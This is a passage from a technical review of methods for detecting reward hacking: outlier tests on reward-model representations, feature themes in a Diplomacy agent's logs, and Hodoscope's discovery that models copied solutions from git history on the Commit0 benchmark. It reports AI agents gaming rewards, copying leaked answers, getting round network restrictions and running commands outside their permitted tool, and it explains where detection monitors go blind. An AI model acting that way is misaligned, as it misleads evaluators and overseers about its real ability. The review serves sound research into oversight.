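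Miao and colleagues make two adjustments that affect these figures. They keep only the reference responses inside a central region, because these fit a Gaussian distribution better. Discarding the most unusual responses shrinks the estimated spread, so the test will probably flag more than 1% of normal responses. They also transform the representations in a way that preserves local differences and makes exploits stand out more. They already had examples of exploits, so their choice of transformation may favour the kinds they knew.

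A developer could measure the real false-alarm rate by running the test on a fresh batch of responses from before reinforcement learning. The exact rate matters less when the outlier share serves as a warning for a whole training run, because a sudden rise is informative even if the share does not start at exactly 1%.

### Evidence from four language models

Miao and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from 15 datasets, ranging from general instructions and factual questions to requests for harmful content. For every combination of model and dataset, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploits lay far from the reference set, while most other responses overlapped with it. The pattern appeared both on t-SNE maps and in the Mahalanobis distances, which do not depend on the maps.

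They also tracked the outlier share during training, for all four models on three datasets and for Llama2-7B on all 15. When the chatbot trained against an ordinary reward model, the share was low at first and later rose sharply. It stayed low when the chatbot trained against InfoRM with an added penalty for outliers.

The 60 combinations are not independent tests, because the datasets supplied different prompts but the chatbots came from only four base models and one training recipe. All four models are small by current standards. The results are mainly maps and histograms, which do not show what share of exploits the test would catch.

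Miao and colleagues did not find the pattern in ordinary reward models. When they mapped responses in the representation of a reward model without a bottleneck, the points were more scattered, and some outliers were normal responses. They conclude that the test works only with InfoRM. Their comparison used two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of Mahalanobis distances. Still, it suggests that developers cannot rely on outliers in just any reward model.

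### The cluster separation index

The 2024 study used a different measure, the *cluster separation index*, which works on groups of responses:

1. Cluster the responses from after training with DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm related to HDBSCAN.
2. Calculate the centroid $c_i$ of each cluster $C_i$.
3. Find the Euclidean distance $d_i$ from each centroid to the nearest response from before training.
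4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results:

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

Suppose 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest earlier response, so the index is $1{,}000 \times 0.5 = 500$. If 100 of them become padded and form a new cluster at a distance of 20, the index rises to $900 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 20 = 2{,}450$.

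In an experiment on prompts that ask for help, when the chatbot trained against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared on the map. Miao and colleagues found similar jumps on 16 datasets. They propose stopping training automatically when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. They acknowledge that the index detects problems with some delay and requires running the chatbot on a set of test prompts.

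The index compares each cluster with only the nearest earlier response, which makes it sensitive to single responses. If the chatbot had produced even one padded response before reinforcement learning, the new cluster in the example might be only 0.5 away from it, and the index would stay at 500. The Mahalanobis distance largely avoids this weakness because one response among thousands has little effect on a mean and a covariance matrix. The published pseudocode for the index also appears to pool all the responses that DBSCAN labels as noise into one group. If these responses are scattered on all sides of the reference set, their centroid may lie in the middle of it, so the index could miss a handful of unrelated exploits.

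The index produces clusters, which is an advantage because a person could read them one by one. The Mahalanobis test produces a list of flagged responses, which a reader would still have to group to learn how many different exploits it contains.

### Is an outlier an exploit?

GPT-4 labelled the exploits in both InfoRM studies from a description of three common patterns: severe repetition, needless refusal and content that strays from the question. The studies therefore test whether the method separates known kinds of exploit from normal responses after the fact, not whether it can find unexpected ones. GPT-4 would probably have labelled a new kind of exploit as normal. Such an exploit would then have counted as a false alarm if it lay far from the reference set, or as a correctly placed normal response if it lay close by.

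The labels seem reasonably accurate. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, asked two experts to judge 200 chatbot responses, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97.5%. But overall agreement can be misleading when exploits are rare. If only five of the 200 responses had been exploits, a judge who called everything normal would also have agreed with the experts on 97.5%. The experts also looked for the same three patterns, so their judgements could not reveal other kinds of exploit.

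The same study tests outliers more directly. GPT-4 could not identify exploits precisely in summaries of forum posts, so Miao and colleagues used InfoRM to label the exploits. The experts agreed with InfoRM on 95% of 200 summaries. This is better evidence for the method because InfoRM had no description of the exploits. But the experts did have one, and looked for summaries that were too long, contained irrelevant information or repeated the original post, so they too might have missed an unfamiliar exploit.

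Another argument for treating outliers as exploits comes from training a chatbot to avoid them. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward,

$$r(x) - \gamma D_M(x),$$

and compared the resulting chatbot with one trained on InfoRM's reward alone. On prompts that try to elicit harmful content, where some exploits had remained, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the Llama2-7B chatbot trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the other chatbot's in 16.3%. On ordinary requests for help, where InfoRM had already removed the visible exploits, the difference was small (28.2% vs. 24.2%). If most outliers had been good responses, discouraging them should have made the chatbot worse. In another experiment, stopping the training when the outlier share rose also improved a chatbot trained against an ordinary reward model.

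These results support using distance as a precaution, which is a weaker claim than saying that outliers are exploits. Miao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the precaution. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, $\theta^{\top} h(x)$. The human comparisons do not determine the weights $\theta$ exactly, but only to within some region around the estimate $\hat{\theta}$. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, the lowest reward consistent with the comparisons is

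$$\hat{\theta}^{\top} h(x) - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h(x)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} h(x)},$$

where $B$ describes the size of the region. The second term has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, and becomes identical to it apart from the constant once $h(x)$ is measured from the reference mean. A large distance therefore means that the reward could be badly wrong, because the reward model has seen few similar responses. It does not mean that the reward is wrong. An excellent response of a new kind would receive the same penalty as an exploit at the same distance.

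Reinforcement learning is meant to change a chatbot's behaviour, so it can be expected to produce good responses of a new kind. In the 2024 study, however, a chatbot trained against InfoRM improved without producing many outliers. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's responses in 57% of comparisons and the responses from before reinforcement learning in 16%. Apparently, a chatbot can improve modestly at conversation without its responses moving far from the reference set. A larger change, such as learning to solve problems it could not solve before, might move them further.

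Refusals are difficult to judge because a chatbot that used to answer dangerous requests should learn to refuse them, and these refusals may differ from the reference set as much as needless ones do. The labelling instructions in the energy-loss study make an exception for refusing requests that involve harassment or violence, but the Mahalanobis test does not. A reader can resolve many of these cases by comparing a flagged response with the chatbot's earlier response to the same prompt and judging which serves the user better.

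The test can also miss an exploit that lies close to the reference set, because information that the bottleneck removes cannot affect the distance. Suppose a chatbot learns to invent sources, and the people who compared responses rarely checked whether sources were real. Whether a source was real would then have little effect on the recorded preferences, so InfoRM might represent real and invented sources in the same way. In that case, the test would not flag the invented ones, however often they occurred.

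Training with the penalty makes such exploits more of a concern, because it discourages responses that the test would flag. Any exploits that remain are likely to be ones that the distance does not capture, so a low outlier share after training is weak evidence that the chatbot is not exploiting the reward model. Miao and colleagues also tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's responses during training. This check is more independent, although GPT-4 may overrate some of the same features as a reward model.

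These experiments all used single responses, limited to 512 tokens during training. Padding or a needless refusal can fill much of such a short text, but a single hacking command would probably change the representation of a long agent run very little. Coding agents also often earn their reward from automatic tests, so a developer would first have to collect human preferences between runs and train a model like InfoRM on them. When Zhong and colleagues tried an HDBSCAN outlier ranking on coding agents, they avoided both problems by embedding summaries of single actions.

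## Diplomacy and the repeated messages in a training run

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe, compete to capture supply centres, and negotiate alliances between moves. For *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play it and searched the logs for behaviour that changed during training. The agent had started to send duplicate messages, which was easy to predict because each message earned a small reward. It also wrote duplicate entries in its diary, which earned nothing.

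### The reward for a message

The agent plays by calling tools. It can look up the state of the board, send a message to another power, submit orders, write notes in a diary and end the current phase of the game. A game lasts ten phases. The reward has five parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1 or −1 |
| Each centre above the starting number | +0.2 |
| Message sent while players are planning moves | +0.02 |
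| Message sent in other phases | −0.05 |
| Malformed tool call | −0.1 |

The message bonus was presumably meant to encourage negotiation. It looks negligible, but 50 messages earn as much as capturing a supply centre. The training algorithm also makes small differences matter. It plays 16 games from the same starting conditions and compares each game's total reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

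$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j.$$

Training makes the choices in games with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose all 16 games end with the same territory, but the agent sent 40 messages in half of them and 90 in the other half. The games with 90 messages get $A_i = +0.5$ and those with 40 get −0.5, even if the extra 50 messages were copies.

Yan and colleagues studied two training runs. Each run had 25 steps, with eight groups of 16 games per step, for a total of 6,400 games across both runs. In one run the agent kept improving, and in the other its reward levelled off.

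### Features from a second model

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that translates a language model's internal state into a long list of numbers called features. If $x$ is the internal state at one token, the features are

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $x$, but training pushes most of its entries to zero while still requiring that $x$ can be reconstructed from it. Single features therefore often respond to one recognisable concept, such as royal titles.

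Yan and colleagues did not use the internal state of the agent itself. They had a separate model, Google's Gemma 3, read the logs, and applied a published autoencoder with about 262,000 features to Gemma's internal state. The features work like tags on a text, so someone with only the logs of a commercial model could use the same method. Most of the analysis used 900 games from the successful run, 36 from each training step:

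1. Split each game into overlapping passages of 1,024 tokens, and record up to 100 of the strongest features at each token.
2. Keep the features in the agent's own output, and combine the values of each feature over the whole game, for example by adding them up.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature correlates with the training step.
4. Have a language model describe the features with the strongest correlations and rate how interesting each one is, from 1 to 5.
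5. Discard features with a rating below 3, and have a language model group the rest into themes, called Meta-Features.

One theme combined four features related to Napoleon and empire. The agent played France, and during training it increasingly wrote to the other powers in the style of an emperor.

The second pipeline used layered summaries. One language model condensed each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed the 36 summaries from each training step into one. Another model read the resulting 50 summaries, which covered both runs, and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour had changed. These mostly concerned strategy, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany. The features captured stylistic details that the summaries largely missed, including ultimatums and the agent's habit of correcting itself mid-thought.

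### Grouping features instead of games

In a table with one row per game and one column per feature, clustering trajectories means grouping similar rows. Yan and colleagues instead had a language model group the columns by reading descriptions of the features, without measuring distances.

This keeps rare actions from being diluted in the embedding of a long run. A game can score high on both "duplicate messages" and "imperial style", whereas most clustering algorithms would put it in only one cluster, probably based on whatever dominated the game. But a reviewer gets a theme and some examples instead of a set of similar games, and nothing marks a game as an outlier.

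The method also depends on the correlation with training step, which uses early games as a comparison group. An exploit that the agent used equally often from the start would have a correlation of zero. A rare exploit that appeared in ten of the 36 sampled games from the last step and nowhere else would have a correlation of about 0.18. A habit that was absent from the first 13 steps and present in every game of the last 12 would reach 0.87, so the rare exploit would probably rank behind many harmless changes in style.

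Yan and colleagues also tried correlating features with each game's reward instead of the training step. This seems a more natural way to find exploits, although features that reflect skilful play would rank highly too. About the same share of the resulting themes passed their automated test.

The filter for interesting features could also remove an exploit that shows up as odd formatting. Its instructions give the highest rating to features that reveal bugs or failures, but the lowest to formatting and punctuation. When Yan and colleagues removed the filter, the share of themes that passed the test stayed about the same, so leaving it out would mainly add reading.

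### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

One of the features that Yan and colleagues found in the successful run responded to duplicate messages. This did not surprise them, since each message earned a bonus of 0.02. While investigating by hand, they noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which a second feature tracked. Counts from a text search agreed with both features and showed that both kinds of duplication became more common late in training.

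The duplicate messages count as an exploit because a copy earns the bonus but presumably adds nothing to a negotiation. Nobody seems to have reported them before this analysis, so they are a new finding. However, anyone who read the list of rewards could have guessed that the agent might send pointless messages, and a short program could have counted exact copies. The case shows that the features can pick up an exploit in a real training run, but it is weak evidence that they would pick up one that nobody could have guessed.

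The diary entries, by contrast, were unexpected, and someone who checked only the actions that earn reward would have had no reason to look at them. But they earned no reward, so they are a side effect of training and not an exploit. Their discovery also depended partly on a human reader. The feature for duplicate messages gave that person a reason to read the logs, and they noticed the diary entries while reading. Yan and colleagues do not report how many features or games they had reviewed by then, so the effort required is unknown.

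They interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a parallel case. Some of the environments in which Anthropic trained the model to operate a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments outside training.

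Another explanation is that the Diplomacy agent's writing deteriorated in general and became more repetitive. Its training did not penalise it for drifting from the original model, and features for garbled text and for switching into foreign languages also increased. If this deterioration caused both kinds of duplicate, the message bonus may have had little to do with either. Training the agent again without the bonus would help to settle this, but Yan and colleagues did not do so, and they acknowledge that they left causes largely untested.

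### An early difference between the two runs

Yan and colleagues also used features to compare the successful run with the one that levelled off. The two runs' rewards looked similar until step 9, but from step 6 a simple classifier using 20 features could distinguish their games with an AUC above 0.8. Most of its predictive power came from a single feature associated with the tool that ends a phase of the game, which only one of the two agents had learned to use correctly.

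A developer could have used this difference to start investigating three steps before the reward curves separated. The failing agent was not exploiting anything, but the same comparison could reveal an exploit that only one of two runs had learned. The study does not compare two successful runs. Such runs might also diverge by step 6 for harmless reasons, in which case a developer would have many false alarms to check.

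### Ratings, an automated test and 32 volunteers

Yan and colleagues evaluated the hypotheses from both pipelines in three ways. First, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses on whether they were worth exploring and easy to apply to new examples. The developers did not know which method had produced each hypothesis.

Second, in an automated test, language models read two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and judged which came earlier or later. They answered once without a hypothesis and once with one, such as "increases with training: aggression". A hypothesis passed if it made the answers significantly more accurate. Finally, 32 volunteers did a similar task with 18 of the hypotheses.

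| Source of hypotheses | Worth exploring (experts) | Easy to apply (experts) | Passed the automated test | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not tested |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but these did worst in both tests.

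The 90% for grouped features is probably too high. When a hypothesis claimed that a behaviour increases, the test drew the later excerpt from passages where the feature was active and the earlier one at random. Suppose the agent used royal titles in a constant 5% of passages throughout training. The later excerpt would always contain a royal title, and the earlier one would only 5% of the time. A judge who had been told that royal titles increase would answer correctly in at least 95% of cases. The test therefore mainly measures whether a description is easy to recognise. When Yan and colleagues drew both excerpts at random, the average gain in accuracy was similar, at 7 to 8 percentage points, which is some reassurance, but they do not report how many hypotheses would have passed under those conditions.

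The results from the volunteers are much less certain than they look in the table. The volunteers gave 277 answers on 18 hypotheses, with and without help, so each hypothesis got about eight assisted answers, and a single answer changes its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Unassisted accuracy also works out to 48% for every hypothesis in the published figures, so the study apparently compared each one with a pooled average, although some pairs of excerpts may have been harder than others. If the descriptions had made no difference, seven or more of 12 hypotheses would still have come out above the baseline about 39% of the time.

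On average, the grouped features raised accuracy by about 9 points and the summary hypotheses lowered it by about 16. The best description, about dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain", raised it by 52 points. The worst, about the agent having less trouble submitting orders, lowered it from 48% to zero. None of the 18 hypotheses was about duplicate messages, so the study did not test whether people would recognise the exploit from its description.

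### Why a plausible description can mislead

Some of the summary hypotheses may be true but impossible to use on a short excerpt. One was that the agent became less likely to be eliminated in the first few years of the game. Nobody can see that in 250 tokens, and a volunteer who tries will focus on something irrelevant. Rare features caused the same problem. For the hypothesis that the agent increasingly negotiated in foreign languages, several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language at all, and accuracy fell by 28 points. A reviewer who read whole games might do better.

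All three hypotheses about behaviour that decreased lowered the volunteers' accuracy. The volunteers had to pick the later excerpt, and some may have picked the one that matched the description, which for a decreasing behaviour is usually the earlier one. With so few answers, this pattern could be a coincidence, but wording every description in terms of what late games look like would easily avoid this confusion.

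Other descriptions may reflect the instructions more than the logs. The prompt for the summary pipeline specified 10 to 20 hypotheses about how behaviour changed, so the model would have had to propose at least ten even if little had changed. The prompt also included an example about an aggressive tone with frequent ultimatums and rejected demands, and one of the 14 hypotheses described almost exactly this. The trend may be real, because a grouped feature for ultimatums raised the volunteers' accuracy by 32 points, but the resemblance to the example makes the hypothesis weaker evidence for it.

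A clear label does not guarantee that a feature is meaningful, either. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which randomised versions of these methods scored similarly to the real ones on automated interpretability. The experts rated whether they would want to explore a hypothesis further, so a high rating measures interest more than accuracy. "Increasing deception", for example, is worth exploring whether or not it is true. Reviewers of image slices made a related mistake when they gave a coherent group a convincing but wrong description.

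A more direct check is to make an agent behave as described and see whether its score changes. Yan and colleagues added ten of the descriptions, with examples, to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, which fits 20 games per condition, but they played ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads give about 0.06. They added all ten descriptions at once, so the experiment cannot show which ones helped. For a suspected exploit, a developer could test one description at a time and check whether the reward rises without play improving.

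### Clustering in a laboratory's own training

Anthropic described its use of clustering during training in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal states. Researchers chose features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception and unsafe behaviour, and added others they had noticed while reading transcripts. They then flagged any transcript in which one of these features peaked above the 99th percentile of a reference set.

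A threshold like this produces many false alarms. With 20 independent features, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. To help filter out the excess, a Claude model clustered the flagged transcripts and removed those with a mundane explanation, such as fiction in which a character deceives someone. Researchers then read the most concerning clusters that remained.

In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. In a third, the model emptied files it was supposed to delete, because a bug in the environment left the model with no tool for deleting them.

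In these cases, the search was only partly open-ended, because the researchers had to name broad concepts in advance, though not the particular exploit. The search might never flag an exploit that the model does not represent as manipulative or forbidden, such as a harmless-looking habit of sending duplicate messages. Anthropic does not report the number of clusters or how many transcripts people read, and the published examples do not show whether clustering found anything that reading the flagged transcripts in random order would have missed.

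Anthropic's most notable finding about reward hacking came from a different review, in which a Claude model summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut a task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 times in 300,000. The review could find such rare behaviour because it rated each summary separately. The Diplomacy study merged its summaries step by step to find trends, and that method would probably have missed it.

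Other developers also audit their training logs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits throughout a training run that led to 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environments. Some environments had leaked the solution, for instance through a project's history of changes. The developers grouped the problems by mechanism, but only to organise problems they had already found. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reports regular audits, and says the confirmed share of reward hacking stayed below 2% throughout training. That figure covers only the hacks that the auditing system recognised.

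## Commit0 and the copied solutions found by comparing models

A project's version history also leaked the solutions in Commit0, a public benchmark that asks coding agents to rewrite Python libraries. Commit0 removes most of the code from a real library and gives the agent the remaining skeleton and a set of tests. The removed code was still in the project's git history, so an agent could list earlier versions with `git log`, open one and copy the original code. In early 2026, Zhong and colleagues discovered this previously unreported leak with Hodoscope, a tool that compares the actions of different agents.

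Until then, people had read the inflated scores as ability. OpenHands (2026), which develops an open-source coding agent, ranks language models on software tasks in its Index and uses Commit0 to measure how well they build programs from scratch. When it launched the Index in January, it praised GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 for this kind of work. In a review on 12 February, *MiniMax M2.5* (2026), OpenHands also praised MiniMax-M2.5, a model with publicly downloadable weights that had come fourth in the Index. Eight days later, Neubig (2026) announced the flaw in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* and published corrected scores, which were lower for all three models.

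### How Hodoscope finds distinctive actions

Where Domino looks for errors, Hodoscope looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in a comparison group, which for Commit0 consisted of other models' runs. Zhong and colleagues describe the full method in their paper of April 2026:

1. Split every run into actions, such as single commands.
2. Have a language model summarise each action by its apparent intent.
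3. Turn each summary into an embedding.
4. Add slightly altered copies of actions from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size.
5. Arrange the embeddings on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, then discard the copies.
6. Estimate how densely each group fills each part of the map.
7. Subtract the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under study.
8. Show a person varied examples from the regions where the difference is large.

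The summaries leave out project names so that the same action gets nearly the same summary in every project. For example, a search for a function in the web framework Django and one in the algebra library SymPy should both become something like "Searched the codebase for a function definition". Otherwise, a behavior that an agent repeats across many libraries would be split among many clusters.

Zhong and colleagues refined the instructions for the summaries using 19 hand-picked actions with the computer's responses, none of which involved reward hacking. They revised the wording until similar actions from different projects had similar embeddings. They didn't tune any settings on Commit0, so the result there does not depend on knowing the flaw in advance. Summarising is the most expensive step because it requires one language model call per action. The whole analysis of another collection,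 with 11,855 actions, cost about $35.

Balancing the groups matters because t-SNE places each point according to its neighbours. If one model contributed most of the actions, those actions would determine most of the layout.

To estimate density, Hodoscope replaces each point on the map with a small, smooth hill (a Gaussian curve) and averages the hills within each group. The resulting density $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is high if group $g$ has many of its actions near point $p$. Because it is an average, a group doesn't get a higher density just by having more actions. With $K$ groups, the density difference for group $g$ is

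$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p).$$

The map shows positive values in red and negative values in blue. Suppose 30% of every model's actions are file reads, and 17% of one model's actions are history lookups, which the other models never make. The densities for file reads roughly cancel, so that region stays pale. The history lookups appear in red for that model, even though it reads files more often than it looks up history.

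t-SNE distorts densities, but this does less harm here than in a search for isolated points. If the map stretches a region, the density of every group in that region falls by about the same factor. The difference gets smaller but normally keeps its sign. Its size is therefore hard to interpret, and Zhong and colleagues use it only to direct a reader's attention, not as a statistical test.

A reviewer can click on points in the red regions or follow a suggested reading order. The order starts with the action that has the largest density difference. After that, the program repeatedly picks the action with the highest score,

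$$\text{score}(i) = w_i \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert,$$

where $S$ is the set of actions already picked, $x_i$ is the position of action $i$ on the map, and $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with the density difference. The weight is at most 0.1 where the group is less common than the others. An action with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest picked action scores 0.45, so it comes before one with a weight of 0.1 at a distance of 3, which scores 0.3. An action right next to a picked one scores almost zero whatever its weight. The reader therefore sees several kinds of distinctive behaviour early on, instead of 20 copies of the same one.

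### A cluster of history lookups

Zhong and colleagues applied Hodoscope to the Commit0 runs of 15 models in the OpenHands Index. MiniMax-M2.5 contributed 940 actions and the other 14 models contributed 17,563. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, a cluster of commands for reading the version history stood out. Zhong and colleagues opened some of these actions and, after less than ten minutes of reading, found that the agent had repeatedly searched the history, identified a version that contained the original code and copied the code.

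Zhong and colleagues later counted the history lookups with a fixed rule that matches commands such as git log and git show. The rule matched 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions, or 17%. Some of these commands may have been harmless, since the rule does not check what the agent did with the output. They give no such count for the other models.

The repair was simple. OpenHands changed its setup to download only the latest version of each project, without the earlier history, and ran the agents again. Neubig reports scores and running times for five models:

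| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

This is a new finding in the strict sense, and the repair is a separate test of it. It is also a more convincing case than the duplicate messages in Diplomacy. Anyone could have predicted those from the list of rewards, but Commit0's scoring rules don't mention version history.

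Still, users of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, had reported the same kind of leak in September 2025, so someone who checked Commit0 for known kinds of leak could have found this one without clustering. The running times were another clue, since MiniMax-M2.5 took less than half as long as any other model in the table. OpenHands had the full logs and the running times, which the Index measures along with accuracy, but its review still treated the score as evidence of skill. With Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues did not need to suspect the history or notice the running time, because the unusual commands stood out.

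### Five tasks or two

All ten published percentages correspond to multiples of one sixteenth. For example, 18.8% is 3/16 and 31.2% is 5/16. This fits Commit0-Lite, a 16-library version of the benchmark that Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) also used in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. MiniMax-M2.5 apparently went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other four models lost two. Their published losses range from 12.4 to 12.6 percentage points because of rounding.

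Two tasks are a small sample. Samway and colleagues moved their Commit0-Lite results to an appendix, partly because even 16 tasks give little statistical power. Agents also rarely produce the same run twice, so a task can change from pass to fail even if the benchmark stays the same.

Two studies of other benchmarks suggest how often this happens. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two identical runs of a coding model on web development tasks. The result changed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), even though the temperature was set to 0, which should remove most of the randomness in a model's choices. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. A rate near 25% would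 fit these results, because if 25% of tasks changed between any two runs, the standard deviation on 500 tasks would be about 1.6 points.

These rates allow a rough calculation for 16 tasks. Assume that each task changes independently with probability $f$, and that changes in either direction are equally likely. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16f}$ tasks, which is 1.4 tasks for $f = 0.115$ and 2 tasks for $f = 0.25$. The chance that a model's score falls by a given amount, with no repair at all, is as follows:

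| Tasks that change between identical runs | Chance of losing two or more | Chance of losing five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 22% | 1.2% |

Noise is therefore unlikely to explain MiniMax-M2.5's fall. Clustering had also pointed to this model before the rerun, so nobody picked it afterwards for having the largest fall. Its running time nearly quadrupled, as one would expect if it now had to write the code itself.

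The calculation has weaknesses. MiniMax-M2.5 drew attention partly because of its high first score, and unusually high scores tend to fall somewhat on a rerun. Tasks may also fail together, for instance when a server has problems. In *WatchPoint*, the pass rate on one web project with about 20 tasks fell from 60% to 25% between identical runs. That drop is larger than MiniMax-M2.5's, but it was the most extreme of 41 projects.

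Whether noise could explain the other four models' losses depends on how many models OpenHands reran. If it reran only the five in the table, the chance that all four would lose at least two tasks by luck is between 0.02% and 0.2%. But the table may list only the models with notable changes. If OpenHands reran all 15, the chance that at least four of the other 14 would lose two or more tasks by luck is 8% at the lower rate of change and 38% at the higher one. Neubig interprets the similar losses as a sign that these models also used the history to some degree. That may be true, but the scores alone are weak evidence for it.

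The running times strengthen the case that MiniMax-M2.1 had relied on the history, since it took 3.6 times as long after the repair. GPT-5.2-Codex and Kimi-K2-Thinking took less than a third longer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner was 27% faster, although losing a shortcut would be expected to slow a model down. Running times also depend on server speed, so the two smaller increases may have nothing to do with the history.

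Checking the log of each solved task to see whether the agent opened the original code and copied it could settle the question more directly than comparing scores again. OpenHands publishes the full logs of its evaluations, so outside researchers could do this too. The logs could also reveal copying that does not show up in the before-and-after scores. If an agent copied a solution it could have written itself, the repair would not lower its score on that task. MiniMax-M2.5 may therefore have copied more than five solutions, even though its net loss was five tasks.

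A count by run would also show how widespread the behaviour was, which the total of 163 history lookups does not. If the agent attempted each task once, those lookups come from at most 16 runs, and a few runs could account for most of them.

### When every group uses the same exploit

The subtraction in Hodoscope's formula removes whatever the groups have in common, including shared exploits. Suppose history lookups make up a share $q$ of MiniMax-M2.5's actions and the same share in $m$ of the 14 other models, while the rest never make them. The difference in share is then

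$$q - \frac{m}{14}\,q = q\left(1 - \frac{m}{14}\right).$$

With $q = 17\%$, the difference is about 16 percentage points if one other model shares the habit and 8.5 points if seven do. If all 14 others do, the difference is zero and the region has no colour on the map, even though every model is copying solutions. The method can therefore detect an exploit that several models share, as may have been the case on Commit0, but not an exploit that all models use equally.

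The result also depends on which models are available. If OpenHands had tested only the two MiniMax models, and both had looked up the history equally often, these commands would not have stood out in the comparison. A developer with logs from only one model cannot make this comparison.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They reply that the need for a comparison is deliberate, because differences between groups let the method work without a description of the exploit. They also expect most exploits to be concentrated in some of the groups. For example, newer models may exploit flaws that older ones do not, and a model may behave differently when the task changes. Without a comparison group, a reviewer can still start with the densest parts of the map. On Commit0, this found a history lookup as quickly as the full method did, because the lookups were so common. In another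 of their tests, the search took much longer without the comparison.

A reviewer can also compare runs that passed with runs that failed, since Hodoscope's software can group actions by any property in the logs, such as the task or the score. If all models copy from the history, and copying usually leads to a pass, history lookups should be more common in the runs that passed. This would not work if agents looked up the history in every run. The map would also highlight ordinary signs of success, such as a final test run without errors. Comparing the same models on another benchmark has a similar weakness, because an agent that checks the history out of habit will probably do so there too.

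The reply is therefore convincing for exploits that only some models have discovered, but less so for flaws so easy to find that every capable model uses them. An older, weaker model could serve as the comparison group, but it would also differ from the newer ones in many harmless ways, which would give the reviewer more clusters to check. Someone also has to choose the comparison before knowing what the exploit is, so finding nothing may only mean that they chose the wrong one.

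Models may also earn reward on Commit0 by reproducing libraries from memory, which scores the same as working out the code. Samway and colleagues report that recent models come close to the maximum score on Commit0-Lite, probably because their training data included its public libraries. Comparing actions would not reveal memorized solutions, because every model may produce them to some extent and they look like ordinary programming in the logs.

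## ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench and how much a reviewer must read

Commit0 alone can't show how much reading this kind of search usually takes, so Zhong and colleagues also ran Hodoscope on two collections of runs that contained known exploits. In one, GPT-5 tampered with tests on tasks that no honest solution could pass. In the other, a coding model looked up future versions of the software it had to repair. For all three collections, they measured how many actions a reviewer must read to reach the first exploit. In Hodoscope's suggested order, the number was 1 on Commit0, 4 on the unsolvable tasks and 3 on the software repairs. In random order, it averaged 6, 91 and 29.

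### Test tampering on unsolvable tasks

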